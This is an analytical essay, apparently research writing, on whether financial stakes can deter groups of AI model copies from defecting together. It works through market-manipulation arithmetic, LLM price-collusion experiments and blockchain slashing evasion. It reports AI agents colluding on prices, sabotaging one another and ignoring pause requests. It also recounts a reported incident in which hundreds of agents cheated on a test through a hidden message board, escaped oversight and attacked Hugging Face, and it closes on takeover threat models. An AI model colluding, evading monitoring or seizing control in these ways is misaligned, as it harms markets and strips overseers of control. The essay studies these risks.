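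Itkin's proof assumes that market depth stays constant. Suppose a trader buys 1,000 shares in a thin market and raises the price by 10 cents, paying an average of 5 cents a share above the starting price. If the market then becomes five times as deep while the price stays up, selling the shares lowers the price by only 2 cents. The trader sells at an average of 9 cents above the starting price and makes $40.

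Trading two related assets can also be profitable in theory, if buying the first moves the price of the second more than buying the second moves the price of the first. Schneider and Lillo found significant such differences between pairs of government bonds on an Italian exchange. But the profit from a simple strategy would have been smaller than the bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices at which a trader can buy and sell.

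Dividing a round trip among copies doesn't change any of this. The market responds to their total buying and selling, and if one copy sells to another at a high price, the seller's profit is the buyer's loss.

### Can a trading agent learn to manipulate prices?

*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) tested whether an agent could find a profitable round trip by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error). In the paper's simulated market, price impact is permanent and grows with only the 0.1 power of trading speed, so a trader can profit by buying slowly and selling fast. After 500 practice runs of 21 steps each, the agent had learned to buy for twenty steps and sell everything in the last.

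The result depended on volatility. At the two lower levels, the agent made a small but statistically significant profit over 1,000 tests. At the higher one, it did better than a method that was given the correct price formula and ten times as much data to estimate its parameters. But at a realistic level, based on Microsoft shares in April 2018, no method made a significant profit, including those given the exact parameters.

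The profit at that level is hard to detect. By the paper's formulas, the best plan with one buying speed and one selling speed earns about 0.001 per round trip, in the simulation's units, while chance price movements typically change the result by about 0.14. It would take roughly 75,000 round trips to tell the profit from luck. One agent would rarely get that much practice, but a thousand copies that traded unrelated stocks and pooled their results would need only about 75 round trips each.

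The simulated market was also much easier to manipulate than a real one, where impact fades and the exponent for large orders is about 0.5. And the agent's reward may have steered it towards the profitable pattern. The reward credited the agent for each purchase at the market price, and when the researchers reversed the sign, the agent learned to sell first instead. Either reward favours trading in one direction until the rules force the agent to close its position, which is already close to the profitable pattern.

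Manipulation is easier when other traders chase rising prices. Tsaknaki and colleagues cite a simulation by Mizuta (2020) in which an algorithm trading among trend-followers discovered the "pump and dump", where a trader pushes a price up and then sells to those who follow.

### Profiting from a second position

Suppose the earlier stock, with $1 billion of daily volume and 2% volatility, has no buy-back. Each copy now holds a contract that gains or loses as much as $12.5 million of the shares would. Each copy has committed not to influence the price but buys $1.25 million of shares anyway. These purchases raise the price, and the contract pays out at the raised price. The price then returns to its starting level, and the copy sells its shares.

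One copy raises the price by about 0.07%, which adds $8,840 to its contract's value. On average, it paid a premium of two thirds of that rise for its shares, so it loses $590 on them and makes $8,250 overall. Fifty copies together raise the price by 0.5%. They gain $3.125 million on their contracts, lose $208,000 on their shares and make about $2.92 million overall, which is 354 times as much as one copy makes.

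If q is the amount each copy buys, E the size of its contract, σ the volatility and V the daily volume, the group's gain is

G(n) = n × (E − ⅔q) × σ√(nq/V)

The number of contracts grows as n and the price rise grows as √n, so the total gain grows as n^(3/2). If price impact were proportional to trade size, as in Kyle's model, the total gain would grow as n².

| Copies | Price rise | Gain on contracts | Loss on shares | G(n) | n × G(1) |
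|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07% | $8,840 | $590 | $8,250 | $8,250 |
| 10 | 0.22% | $280,000 | $18,600 | $261,000 | $82,500 |
| 50 | 0.50% | $3.13 million | $208,000 | $2.92 million | $412,000 |
| 80 | 0.63% | $6.32 million | $422,000 | $5.90 million | $660,000 |

The fiftieth copy adds about $87,000 to the group's gain, compared with $30 in the buy-back. Market impact limited the gain in the buy-back, but here it creates the gain. Copies also make more in one large group than in several small ones. If they split up, with 25 manipulating one stock and 25 another, they would make $2.06 million in total.

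The example assumes the contracts pay out when the price is at its highest. If they paid on the average price during the buying, fifty copies would still make $1.88 million. The example also ignores the effect of the final sale on the price. If selling the shares pushed the price below its starting level by as much as buying them had raised it, the loss on the shares would double and the group would make $2.71 million. In both cases, fifty copies would still make 354 times as much as one.

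The assumption that every copy buys its shares is more doubtful. Each copy pays for its own purchase, while the higher price benefits them all. If the other 49 are buying, a copy that doesn't buy saves about $4,170 and loses only $630 on its contract. If each copy acted only for itself, about seven would buy and the group would make $1.16 million. That is too little buying, whereas copies acting for themselves in the buy-back bought too much. But $1.16 million is still 140 times what one copy makes alone, so the gains compound even without a plan. All the copies would buy if a single owner collected the whole gain, or if they were identical and expected one another to make the same choice.

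A loan secured on the asset can also serve as the second position. Suppose a lender advances 80% of a token's market price. If copies that own the token push its price up by more than a quarter, they can borrow more than their tokens were originally worth, keep the money and abandon the tokens. They would lose money by doing this after a smaller rise, so the gain has a threshold. Raising the price of an asset with 2% daily volatility by a quarter would require buying 156 times its daily volume under the square-root law, which is far beyond the range where the law holds. This manipulation is therefore realistic only for very volatile or thinly traded assets.

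### What stops the gain from growing

Someone has to take the other side of the contracts. Fifty copies hold $625 million of exposure, or 62.5% of a day's trading in the shares. If they built that exposure by buying shares, they would raise the price by about 1.6% before the manipulation began, and they would pay for that rise. So they need either a second market much deeper than the market for the shares, or a counterparty who sells at a fixed price. Counterparties who suspect manipulation will charge more or stop selling.

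Price impact also seems to level off above about 10% of daily volume, which eighty copies would reach. If it stopped growing there, each further copy would add about $71,000, so the total gain would rise in a straight line. The gain per copy would still be far more than one copy makes alone.

A position limit on the whole group works better. Suppose the copies together can hold contracts on at most $100 million of shares, a limit that eight copies reach. The group's gain exceeds the sum of the stand-alone gains up to 35 copies, equals it at 36 and is smaller beyond that. The group's gain peaks at about $298,000 with 40 copies. Limiting each copy to $12.5 million does not have this effect, because the total allowance grows with every added copy.

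To enforce a group limit, an exchange has to know which accounts belong to the group. Checking for common ownership would miss copies of one model working for fifty different firms. Each copy would buy only 0.125% of the day's volume, so an exchange that checked one account at a time would probably see nothing unusual. It could more easily notice fifty accounts with similar contracts buying the same stock on the same day.

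### The case against Jane Street

In July 2025, India's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), alleged a similar pattern in an interim order against the American trading firm Jane Street. Jane Street denies the allegation, and the case is not one of AI agents defecting. The order, in the National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025), concerns the Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank stocks, and options that pay according to its level.

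SEBI examined January 17, 2024 in most detail. The index opened about 3% down after one of the banks reported disappointing results. Between 9:15 and 11:47 a.m., Jane Street's companies bought a net Rs 4,370 crore of the banks' shares and futures, which are contracts to buy shares later at a set price. A crore is 10 million rupees, or about $120,000 at the time. They also used options to bet that the index would fall, with a position equivalent to Rs 32,115 crore of shares. In the afternoon they sold almost everything they had bought. They lost Rs 61.6 crore on the shares and futures and made about Rs 735 crore, or $88 million, on the options.

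These trades had similar proportions to the fifty-copy example. The purchases were about 6% of the day's trading in the shares and their futures, compared with 6.25% in the example, and the options position was 7.3 times as large as the purchases, rather than ten times. The options market was much deeper than the market for the underlying shares. Trading in Bank Nifty options, measured by equivalent exposure, was 353 times trading in those shares. About 1.6 million people and firms traded the options, while fewer than 5,000 traded the shares of all three of the largest banks.

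It's much less clear how far the firm moved the index. SEBI compared each trade's price with the previous trade's and added up the differences. By this measure, Jane Street pushed the index up by 49,048 points during the morning and everyone else pushed it down by 49,194. The index stood at about 47,000, so these sums can't be how far each side moved it. They count every small change, including those that reversed moments later.

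The square-root law suggests a smaller effect. With 2% volatility, buying 6% of the day's volume would raise the index by about 0.5%, and selling it again could lower the index by the same amount. That would explain between a fifth and two fifths of the options profit. The rest would have come from a fall in the index that would have happened anyway. This is a rough estimate, because volatility may have been higher that day and the market may have been thin in the first few minutes, when the index rose by about 600 points. SEBI also chose most of the days it studied from the firm's 30 most profitable, which would tend to be days when the market also moved in the firm's favour for other reasons.

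SEBI reported the same strategy on 15 of the 18 days it analysed up to March 2025. On the other three, it alleged that Jane Street had traded heavily near the close to move the index's final value. SEBI put the unlawful gains at about Rs 4,843 crore and barred four Jane Street companies from the market.

Jane Street's lawyer told the appeal tribunal that the bank stocks rose or fell regardless of the firm's trading, and that they rose when it sold shares, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). The firm also says that earlier reviews by the exchange and by SEBI's own surveillance department found no evidence of manipulation. Those reviews covered January 2023 to April 2024 (Kochuveedan, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, 2026), a period that includes January 17.

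The two sides also dispute a February 2025 warning in which the exchange told the firm to avoid large positions. SEBI says the firm was still running very large ones in May. According to Business Standard's *Jane Street to SAT* (2026), the firm says it stopped trading for a few weeks and resumed when nobody explained what "large" meant, although an internal SEBI report had used a figure of Rs 500 crore. The options position on January 17, 2024 was 64 times that figure.

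The tribunal has not yet ruled on whether manipulation took place. Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reports that on October 21, 2026 the tribunal finished hearing a narrower dispute about which documents SEBI must hand over, and said it would decide later. SEBI told the tribunal that its investigation was continuing. SEBI had lifted the trading ban after the firm paid the Rs 4,843 crore into escrow, but by early October the firm had not resumed trading in India.

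Even if the firm wins its appeal, its accounts show how easily a regulator could miss this kind of gain by looking at one market at a time. Between January 2023 and March 2025, the four companies lost Rs 7,687 crore on shares and futures and made Rs 43,289 crore on index options, most of which SEBI has not alleged to be unlawful. SEBI first linked the companies through the email domain on their account applications, and treated them as one group because they had common ownership. Copies of an AI model could divide the work further, with some only buying shares and others only holding options. The copies buying shares would lose money by defecting, so an auditor looking for suspicious profits would clear them.

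Smaller groups may be able to do something similar in thinner markets, where it takes less money to move a price. In September 2026 SEBI took action against two related companies over trading in smaller and less liquid stocks. The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026) reports that they allegedly took turns trading futures to distort prices and profited on options.

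### Models that profit from market stress

In *Financial Stability in Focus*, the Bank of England (2025) warned that trading models might learn that market stress gives them more chances to profit, and then act to make stress more likely. It did not report that any model had done this.

In the fifty-copy example, the gain is proportional to volatility, because the same purchases move the price further when volatility is higher. If volatility doubled from 2% to 4%, the group would make $5.83 million instead of $2.92 million. If daily volume also halved, it would make about $8.25 million. In the buy-back, by contrast, doubling volatility would cut the group's maximum gain from $104,000 to $26,000. A group that holds the right contracts therefore has a reason to prefer markets under stress, and it might help cause that stress.

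However, the results of Tsaknaki and colleagues suggest that volatility also makes manipulation harder to learn, because chance price movements make its profit harder to detect. A model might therefore be more likely to learn the strategy in calm markets but gain most from it in a crisis. Testing the model only in calm markets or only in a crisis could miss the danger.

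## What have experiments and incidents shown about AI instances acting together?

The examples so far assumed that copies of one model would make the same choice or follow a plan that gave them different jobs. Researchers have begun to test how often real copies match one another and whether larger groups do better. Few of these experiments measured what defectors would gain, so most of the evidence about V(n) is indirect and comes from prices, errors and test scores.

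### Do copies act alike without agreeing?

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and 16 language models questions with many possible answers, such as naming a city. In one version, two players earned a reward for giving the same answer without communicating. Copies of the same model matched 72% of the time, and people 31%. When the reward was instead for giving different answers, copies still matched 27% of the time, and people 3.5%.

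The first result suggests that copies could easily reach some thresholds, such as the one for the approval agents. The second suggests that they would be bad at spreading out. In the earlier case of fifty contracts worth $10,000 each, two copies choosing at random pick the same contract 2% of the time, and fifty copies would take $318,000 in total. If two copies picked the same contract 27% of the time, the fifty copies would empty about 4 to 20 contracts and take $40,000 to $200,000. The total would be lowest if they clustered on a few favourites and highest if they had a single favourite and otherwise spread out.

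The models often wrote in their reasoning that they should pick something obscure, so copies may have arrived at the same obscure answer. Telling them that the other player was an identical copy made little difference on average. They did better when the researchers told them to list many answers and choose one at random. Pairs of different models matched less often than copies did, whether or not matching was rewarded.

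Anthropic's agents also made the same choices when they had no reason to. Eighteen of 30 agents chose the same name for their version of a game's code. Several agents in separate runs of a writing workshop gave their first story the same title, although nobody had suggested a subject.

In another of these experiments, agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could talk to one another. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply lowered their own rewards. In a textbook version of the game, two players earn $3 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns $5 and its partner nothing. Compared with mutual cooperation, a lone defector therefore earns $2 more, but two defectors earn $4 less between them. The gain disappears because each defector's only possible victim is also defecting, a problem that copies stealing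 from outsiders don't have.

### Shared errors in a simulated market

Using different models may not prevent AI instances from acting alike. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models from several companies. Each model chose trades in 64 scenarios, which varied in the gap between a share's price and its true value, how the price had been moving and what analysts thought. After the researchers removed the part of each trade that this gap could explain, the remainders were more strongly correlated between more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference to the correlation.

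If σ² is the variance of one model's leftover trade and ρ is the average correlation between models, the variance of the average across N models is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first part shrinks as models are added, but the second stays the same. Ross and colleagues put σ² at 0.021 and the second part, ρσ², at 0.010, so ρ is a little under 0.5. By this formula, the combined leftover trades of a hundred such models would typically be about 69 times as large as one model's. The total would be only 10 times as large if the models were independent, because most of the trades would cancel out.

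These figures probably overstate how often models make the same mistakes. A leftover trade can be a sensible response to price trends or analysts' views, which every model saw. The researchers also averaged five answers from each model before comparing them, which removes some of the randomness that single agents would have. The 21 pairs they compared also came from only seven models.

They then simulated a market in which a share's true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. AI traders, all using the same model, replaced some or all of the traders who bought and sold at random. With each of the three models tested, the price stayed closer to the true value as the AI traders' share of the market grew.

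The result reversed when every AI trader read the same false commentary, claiming that the share's estimated value was 25% to 30% too high. When all the traders were AI agents, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders pushed the price towards the true value, less than the 50% expected by chance. The commentary also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly tested whether they would follow planted instructions.

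The simulation can't show how the danger grows with the number of agents. The researchers varied the AI traders' share of the market but not the total number of traders. The price also responded to the average order per trader, so ten times as many traders placing the same orders would have moved it by the same amount. Ross and colleagues say population size still needs testing.

They also measured errors in the price, not anyone's profit. Agents that believed the commentary sold shares for less than they were worth. The gain would go to whoever planted the commentary and had bet on a fall, much as the fifty copies in the earlier example profited from contracts on a price they had moved. That person wouldn't need to control any of the traders.

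### What AI sellers gain by keeping prices high

Price-fixing experiments come closer to measuring V(n). In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), Keppo, Li and colleagues had two to five copies of a small DeepSeek model sell competing products. The researchers told each copy to maximise its own long-run profit. The copies could see one another's past prices but couldn't communicate. Over ten runs for each group size, final prices averaged 22% above the competitive price with two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five.

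Keeping prices high counts as defection if the sellers have committed to compete. The competitive price is the one at which no seller could earn more by changing its own price alone, so a seller that charges more while the rest compete earns less. A lone defector therefore gains nothing, as in the threshold cases, and any gain the group makes is compounding.

The percentages understate what the larger groups achieved. They all use the competitive price for two sellers, $1.47, but that price falls as more sellers join. Under the paper's demand formula, the competitive price p for each group size satisfies

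p = c + μ/(1 − s)

Here c is the cost of the product ($1), s is each seller's share of the potential customers, and μ (0.25) measures how little customers care about price differences. The table uses this formula to compare each group's prices with its own competitive price. It also estimates the extra profit per round in a market with 1,000 potential customers, assuming every seller charges the average price.

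| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Difference | Group's extra profit | Extra profit per seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% | $208 | $104 |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | 46% | $390 | $130 |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | 23% | $272 | $68 |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | 15% | $192 | $38 |

Adding a third seller nearly doubles the group's gain, and adding a fourth and fifth reduces it. Three sellers may have done best partly by luck, because the price that maximises their joint profit is $2.00, a round number that copies could easily settle on. For two sellers, that price is $1.92.

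The figures for five sellers are the least certain. Their prices never settled within the 1,000-round limit, so Keppo and colleagues reported the lowest of the five final prices, and the true gain was probably higher. The test for whether prices had settled was also harder for larger groups to pass, because every pair of sellers had to stay within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, and five sellers form ten pairs while two form one. Groups of two passed after an average of 195 rounds, groups of three after 208 and groups of four after 542.

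Each new seller also adds a product and increases competition, so the target changes along with the size of the group. A cleaner test would keep the number of sellers fixed and vary how many were copies of one model.

Copies with the same instructions seem especially good at keeping prices high. When one of two sellers maximized only the current round's profit, the price was 10% above the competitive level instead of 22%. When one couldn't see its rival's past prices, the price was 7% above. But pairing the model with a smaller version of itself made almost no difference.

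A private channel may help larger groups collude. Anthropic put three to eight agents with the same costs in a similar pricing game, where each tried to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Anthropic considers this collusion too, although sellers with the same costs might also match prices when they compete.

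So eight agents that can talk to each other may be able to do what five silent ones could not. But the two experiments used different models, and Anthropic didn't report how profits changed between three sellers and eight.

### When a high price isn't a cartel

A higher price doesn't always mean a higher profit. When Keppo and colleagues repeated the two-seller experiment with GPT-5-mini, a more capable model, the average price rose to $2.31. This is well above the $1.92 that would maximise the sellers' joint profit, and it drives away many customers. By the same calculation as in the table, the GPT-5-mini pair would make only $33 more than under competition, compared with $208 more for the DeepSeek pair.

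The GPT-5-mini sellers may simply have misread their market. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) distinguishes this from an enforced cartel, in which a seller that undercuts the others can expect them to cut their own prices until undercutting no longer pays. Prices alone can't show whether the others would respond this way. The difference matters because sellers that have misread their market may lower their prices once they understand it better, whereas members of an enforced cartel have a reason to keep them high.

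AI traders can also miss the competitive price without colluding. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated a 1962 experiment in which buyers and sellers trade in an open auction and each knows only what the product is worth to them. The competitive price was $2.00. In the fifth round, human traders had averaged $2.03, while groups of AI traders averaged $2.24, $2.13 or $1.82, depending on the model.

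In the DeepSeek experiment, two sellers whose goal covered only the current round charged $1.47, exactly the competitive price. The model could therefore find that price when it had no reason to think ahead, which makes misreading a less likely explanation for the experiment's results. Two GPT-5-mini sellers with the same goal charged about $1.05, far below the competitive price, so that model's results are harder to interpret.

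Instances of the same model may collude on prices in one deployment and compete in another. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that agents could keep prices high when they set a new price every round after seeing the full history of their rivals' prices. Agents that updated their pricing only occasionally, using summaries of their own profits, moved towards the competitive price when they faced each other. A safety test in one setup could therefore give the wrong answer for the other.

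Practice may make collusion more stable without increasing total profit. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026), an AI model repeatedly reviewed two sellers' results and rewrote the instructions they shared. After three rewrites, each seller's profit was closer to what it would earn if the two priced as a monopoly, but their total profit hadn't changed significantly.

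### Larger teams on one project

Sellers in a cartel can all do the same thing, but some joint gains require many different pieces of work to fit together. Anthropic tested this kind of teamwork by giving groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build an online fantasy game. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of proposed changes that were merged into the shared code fell steeply as the teams grew. The teams of 80 proposed 876 and 980 changes, but most were never merged. Changes often conflicted with one another, and the agents then abandoned them.

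Newer models got most of their changes accepted. With Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, this was mainly because the agents kept to their own files, so they hardly worked together. Only Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and got most of its changes accepted. Assigning roles in advance or putting one agent in charge made little difference, and none of the models produced a good game.

The total number of accepted changes can rise even as the share accepted falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten agents get 80 of 100 changes accepted and eighty agents get 240 of 800 accepted. The share drops from 80% to 30%, but the total triples with eight times as many agents. With the older models, the gains from a theft with many interdependent parts might have levelled off for the same reason. The results for Sonnet 5 suggest that this limit may not last.

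Groups also have trouble using what their members know. In another experiment, Anthropic gave four agents different facts about a decision, such as whom to hire. The facts all four had favoured the wrong option, so they could choose correctly only if each agent told the others what it alone knew and they used that information. Groups using Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups using other models 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Copies that can't combine what they know would also be less dangerous than the well-informed large trader in the model of currency attacks.

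Copies with conflicting instructions may also fight. When three copies were each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, they sabotaged one another's work. Almost all the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, but most runs with the two older models ended by force or not at all. Copies of one model working for different firms would often have different instructions too, so they might interfere with one another before they could defect together.

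### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Agents sometimes work together without being asked. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) gave agents a place to store files without telling them that other agents could read it. In two versions of the experiment, they coordinated successfully in 49 and 47 of 50 runs. When each agent had a private store instead, they never coordinated. Small changes in the instructions had large effects. When the researchers removed an ordinary instruction to check the workspace again before submitting, one model's successes fell from 50 out of 50 runs to 1.

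In July 2026, a much larger group of agents did this during OpenAI's tests of its models' hacking skills. They were supposed to work separately. Greenblatt (2026), summarising an investigation by the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

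OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents shared discoveries, continued one another's work and divided up tasks. Some offered their expertise in exchange for help. OpenAI says that by pooling their work and computing power, the agents achieved far more than one could have alone.

That doesn't settle whether their gains compounded, because 700 agents would also achieve far more than one if gains only added up. Showing compounding would require comparing the group with 700 agents working separately, and OpenAI didn't report such a comparison. Anthropic did compare agents working together with agents working separately in the search for software flaws, and the two approaches found similar numbers of flaws per token in the core code.

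The group may still have been able to do things its members couldn't. Of the test's 898 problems, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board. So agents seem to have sought help mainly where working alone gained them nothing. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson argues that sharing discoveries let the agents carry out an attack that might otherwise have failed. He also expects coordination to help more in real attacks than in a search for flaws, partly because a group can do more before defenders respond.

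Some agents also held up others' work and ignored requests to pause. Earlier in July, heavy agent activity had knocked out an internal system the agents depended on. The agents in Anthropic's experiment similarly flooded their job queue.

The agents did not all act alike. Some refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. Others overcame their doubts when they saw what their peers were doing. One agent hesitated over an unauthorised action but went ahead after another told it to. In the theory of currency attacks, a visible first move can also draw in others who would have stayed out. But Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it's hard to tell how much the group influenced their behaviour.

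The attack did not improve the agents' test scores. Most already had the answers they needed from cheating, but they wrongly believed that the scoring system would also check how they had found them, so many kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they could have stopped. The attack still did harm. The agents got into dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took some private data, and OpenAI paused part of its own training programme afterwards. The agents acted on what they expected to gain, so a stake based on what they actually gained would not have deterred them.

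The incident also complicates the earlier argument that a larger group is likely to be caught sooner. More defectors leave more evidence, but the evidence helps only if someone is looking for it. An agent left the first unauthorised message on May 12, during training. One OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July didn't know about the message board. Repairs to the system happened to erase it, and agents had built another by July 8. The alert that led OpenAI to connect its agents to the attack came on July 19, after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI says that its usual monitoring of models' reasoning, which wasn't running on these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. A partial shutdown may also achieve little if the same agents, or new copies of them, can start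 again.

Like OpenAI's models, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 have coordinated without permission. Anderson reports that the UK AI Security Institute saw them do this across test runs that were meant to be separate. He also describes a 2025 spying campaign in which human hackers split the work into harmless-looking tasks for different copies of Claude, to get around safeguards that might have blocked the whole job. Dividing the work made a joint gain possible even though the copies had not decided to defect.

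None of these incidents shows how much money AI instances gained by defecting together. Researchers could estimate this in a simulation by sending 1, 10 and 100 copies after the same target, giving each copy the same budget and counting what they took. Running the test with and without a way for the copies to communicate would help separate the effects of coordination from those of copies acting alike. Developers rarely publish group tests. According to Anderson, the safety reports released with new models contained only two examples by August 2026: some basic tests of Claude Opus 5 and a simulated contest between vending-machine businesses.

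## What if the group could take control of the system that enforces the stakes?

In the examples so far, someone outside the group decided whether the defectors lost their stakes. If the thousand copies that pay suppliers also managed the accounts holding their stakes, they could steal the payments and then return the stakes to themselves.

The argument that no stake can match some joint gains has three premises:

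1. Enough instances acting together could take control of something others depend on, such as a payment system, a data centre or a government function.
2. Control is worth more than any sum posted in advance, or the defectors don't value it in money at all.
3. Whoever has control can block the forfeiture or recover the stake, so the expected penalty falls as the gain rises.

The argument holds if the group can take control and either of the other two conditions is met. If control is worth more than the stakes, the group gains by taking it even when every instance forfeits its stake. If the group can block the forfeiture, it gains even when control is worth little.

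Blockchains offer the most exact test of whether a group can avoid losing its stakes by controlling the system that enforces them. On some blockchains, the participants who post stakes also vote on which evidence of wrongdoing enters the record.

### Voting to hide the evidence

On Ethereum, validators each lock up at least 32 ether, the blockchain's currency, and vote on which blocks of transactions join the chain. If a validator votes for two conflicting blocks, its two signed votes prove the offence. Another validator can earn a reward by putting this proof in a block, and the offender then loses some or all of its locked ether, a penalty called slashing. According to eth2book.info's *Part 2*, a technical guide to Ethereum, the penalty is light for an isolated offence and severe when many validators offend within a short time. Each member of a larger group therefore risks losing more,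 up to a point.

A group with more than half the votes may be able to avoid the penalty. Suppose attackers with 55% of the votes have signed conflicting blocks. Whenever an honest validator publishes a block containing proof of this, the attackers vote for a rival block that leaves it out. Ethereum's software follows the branch with more votes, so the proof drops off the chain. If the attackers can keep this up until they have withdrawn their stakes, they lose nothing.

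They then pay only for tying up their money. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) explains that without a penalty afterwards, an attack costs about as much as renting the stake. At 5% interest a year, tying up $10 billion for a day costs about $1.4 million.

*Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (2023) is more optimistic about Ethereum, arguing that slashing keeps the cost of corrupting a majority high as long as the attackers still have a stake to lose on the true chain. Whether they do depends on which chain users treat as the true one.

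### Abandoning the captured chain

Users can leave a captured blockchain. *Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense*, a guide on the project's website, describes how honest validators could start a new branch from before the attack and remove the attackers' stakes from it. If exchanges and applications followed them, the attackers would keep their ether only on a chain that hardly anyone used. A milder response would be to expel the attackers without taking their money. They would then have to queue to rejoin, and the queue admits validators so slowly that doubling the total stake takes about 200 days.

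Leaving the captured chain would also hurt honest users. It could cancel payments made after the attack, even for goods already delivered, and people who had profited on that chain might oppose it. Users would also have to act before the attackers could sell. The Block's *Vitalik Buterin pushes for Ethereum to respond to 51% attacks* reports a proposal by Buterin, Ethereum's lead founder, to have honest users' computers automatically reject a censoring majority and settle on the same minority chain. He accepts that not every computer would switch.

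Budish and colleagues prove when a blockchain can guarantee that attackers lose their stakes while honest participants keep theirs. Honest participants must receive proof identifying at least some of the attackers before the attackers can sell, and must then agree on a new record without the attackers' stakes. The paper describes a system that achieves this against attackers with less than two thirds of the total stake, provided that honest validators stay active and messages arrive within a known time, which could be days or weeks. Attackers with a majority of the votes can therefore still lose their stakes.

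If delays have no known limit, however, attackers with a third of the stake can defeat any such system, because they can sell their stake before honest participants discover the attack. This is one reason Ethereum makes validators wait to withdraw their stakes.

The two-thirds limit applies to systems that must keep running when the holders of almost a third of the stake misbehave. A system that had to tolerate only 10% could punish attackers who held up to 90% of the stake, but a group with just over 10% could then halt it. Making forfeiture harder to escape can therefore make it easier for a small group to hold the system to ransom.

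These guarantees cover attackers who confirm conflicting transactions, which leaves signed proof, but attackers who only block other people's transactions may leave none. *The governance / fairness tradeoff in Casper*, a discussion of Ethereum's design, points out that from inside the system, a majority blocking a minority's votes looks the same as a minority going offline through its own fault. Punishing both sides would hurt innocent validators. Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Explains Why Minimmit Could Outperform Casper FFG on Ethereum* reports that Buterin considers censorship far worse than reversing confirmed blocks, which leaves a great deal of evidence.

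For most AI agents, an insurer, an escrow company or a court would probably decide which of them forfeit their stakes. The evidence would often be activity logs, which a group that controls the servers might be able to edit. But the group can't outvote a court, even with a thousand copies. An escrow company that keeps its own logs and doesn't use the same model as the agents would be much harder for the group to take over than a blockchain on which it holds most of the votes.

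Abandoning a captured system also works only if enough of its users are outside the group. If copies of one model ran the exchanges and advised people on which chain to follow, they could capture the chain and discourage users from leaving it.

### Why the chance of success matters

A group that can block forfeiture by taking control still has to succeed first. *STAKESURE* (2024), a proposal for stronger staking rules, notes that a validator that takes a bribe to join an attack loses its stake if the attack fails. Let p be the chance of success, W the value of control and T the group's total stake. If the group forfeits only when it fails, an attempt loses money on average when

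(1 − p) × T > p × W

The table shows how large T must be if control is worth $1 billion. In the last column, outsiders have a 50% chance of taking the stakes even after a successful attack, but the group keeps the $1 billion.

| Chance of success | Stake needed if success blocks forfeiture | Stake needed if outsiders have a 50% chance of imposing it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $111 million | $105 million |
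| 50% | $1 billion | $667 million |
| 90% | $9 billion | $1.6 billion |
| 99% | $99 billion | $2.0 billion |

If a takeover is certain to succeed and blocks forfeiture, no stake is large enough to deter the group. If there is still a 50% chance of forfeiture afterwards, a stake of just over $2 billion is enough. So even an unreliable fallback for enforcing forfeiture can make a great difference. It would help even more if leaving the captured system also destroyed the group's gains.

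### What is control worth?

Control of a system can be worth much less than the money that passes through it. Attackers with most of Ethereum's votes can't create ether or empty other people's accounts, because every computer on the network checks each transaction against the rules. But they can spend the same money twice, block transactions, and profit from choosing the order of transactions. Copies that captured a payment processor would face similar limits, since banks could refuse its transfers and customers could stop using it. The gain in such cases may be very large, but someone can estimate it and compare it with the stakes.

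Control of a government, or of the company that trains future AI models, is much harder to put a price on. A group that controlled a government could also rewrite the laws that make its stakes enforceable, and might be able to take more money than it had ever posted.

A stake also has little effect on an instance whose goal isn't money. The agents in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face were trying to get higher test scores. An instance trying to avoid shutdown might forfeit any sum, particularly if its employer had posted the stake. A larger stake could give the employer a stronger reason to supervise the instance, but this helps only while the employer can stop the instance.

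### The case that AI copies could seize power

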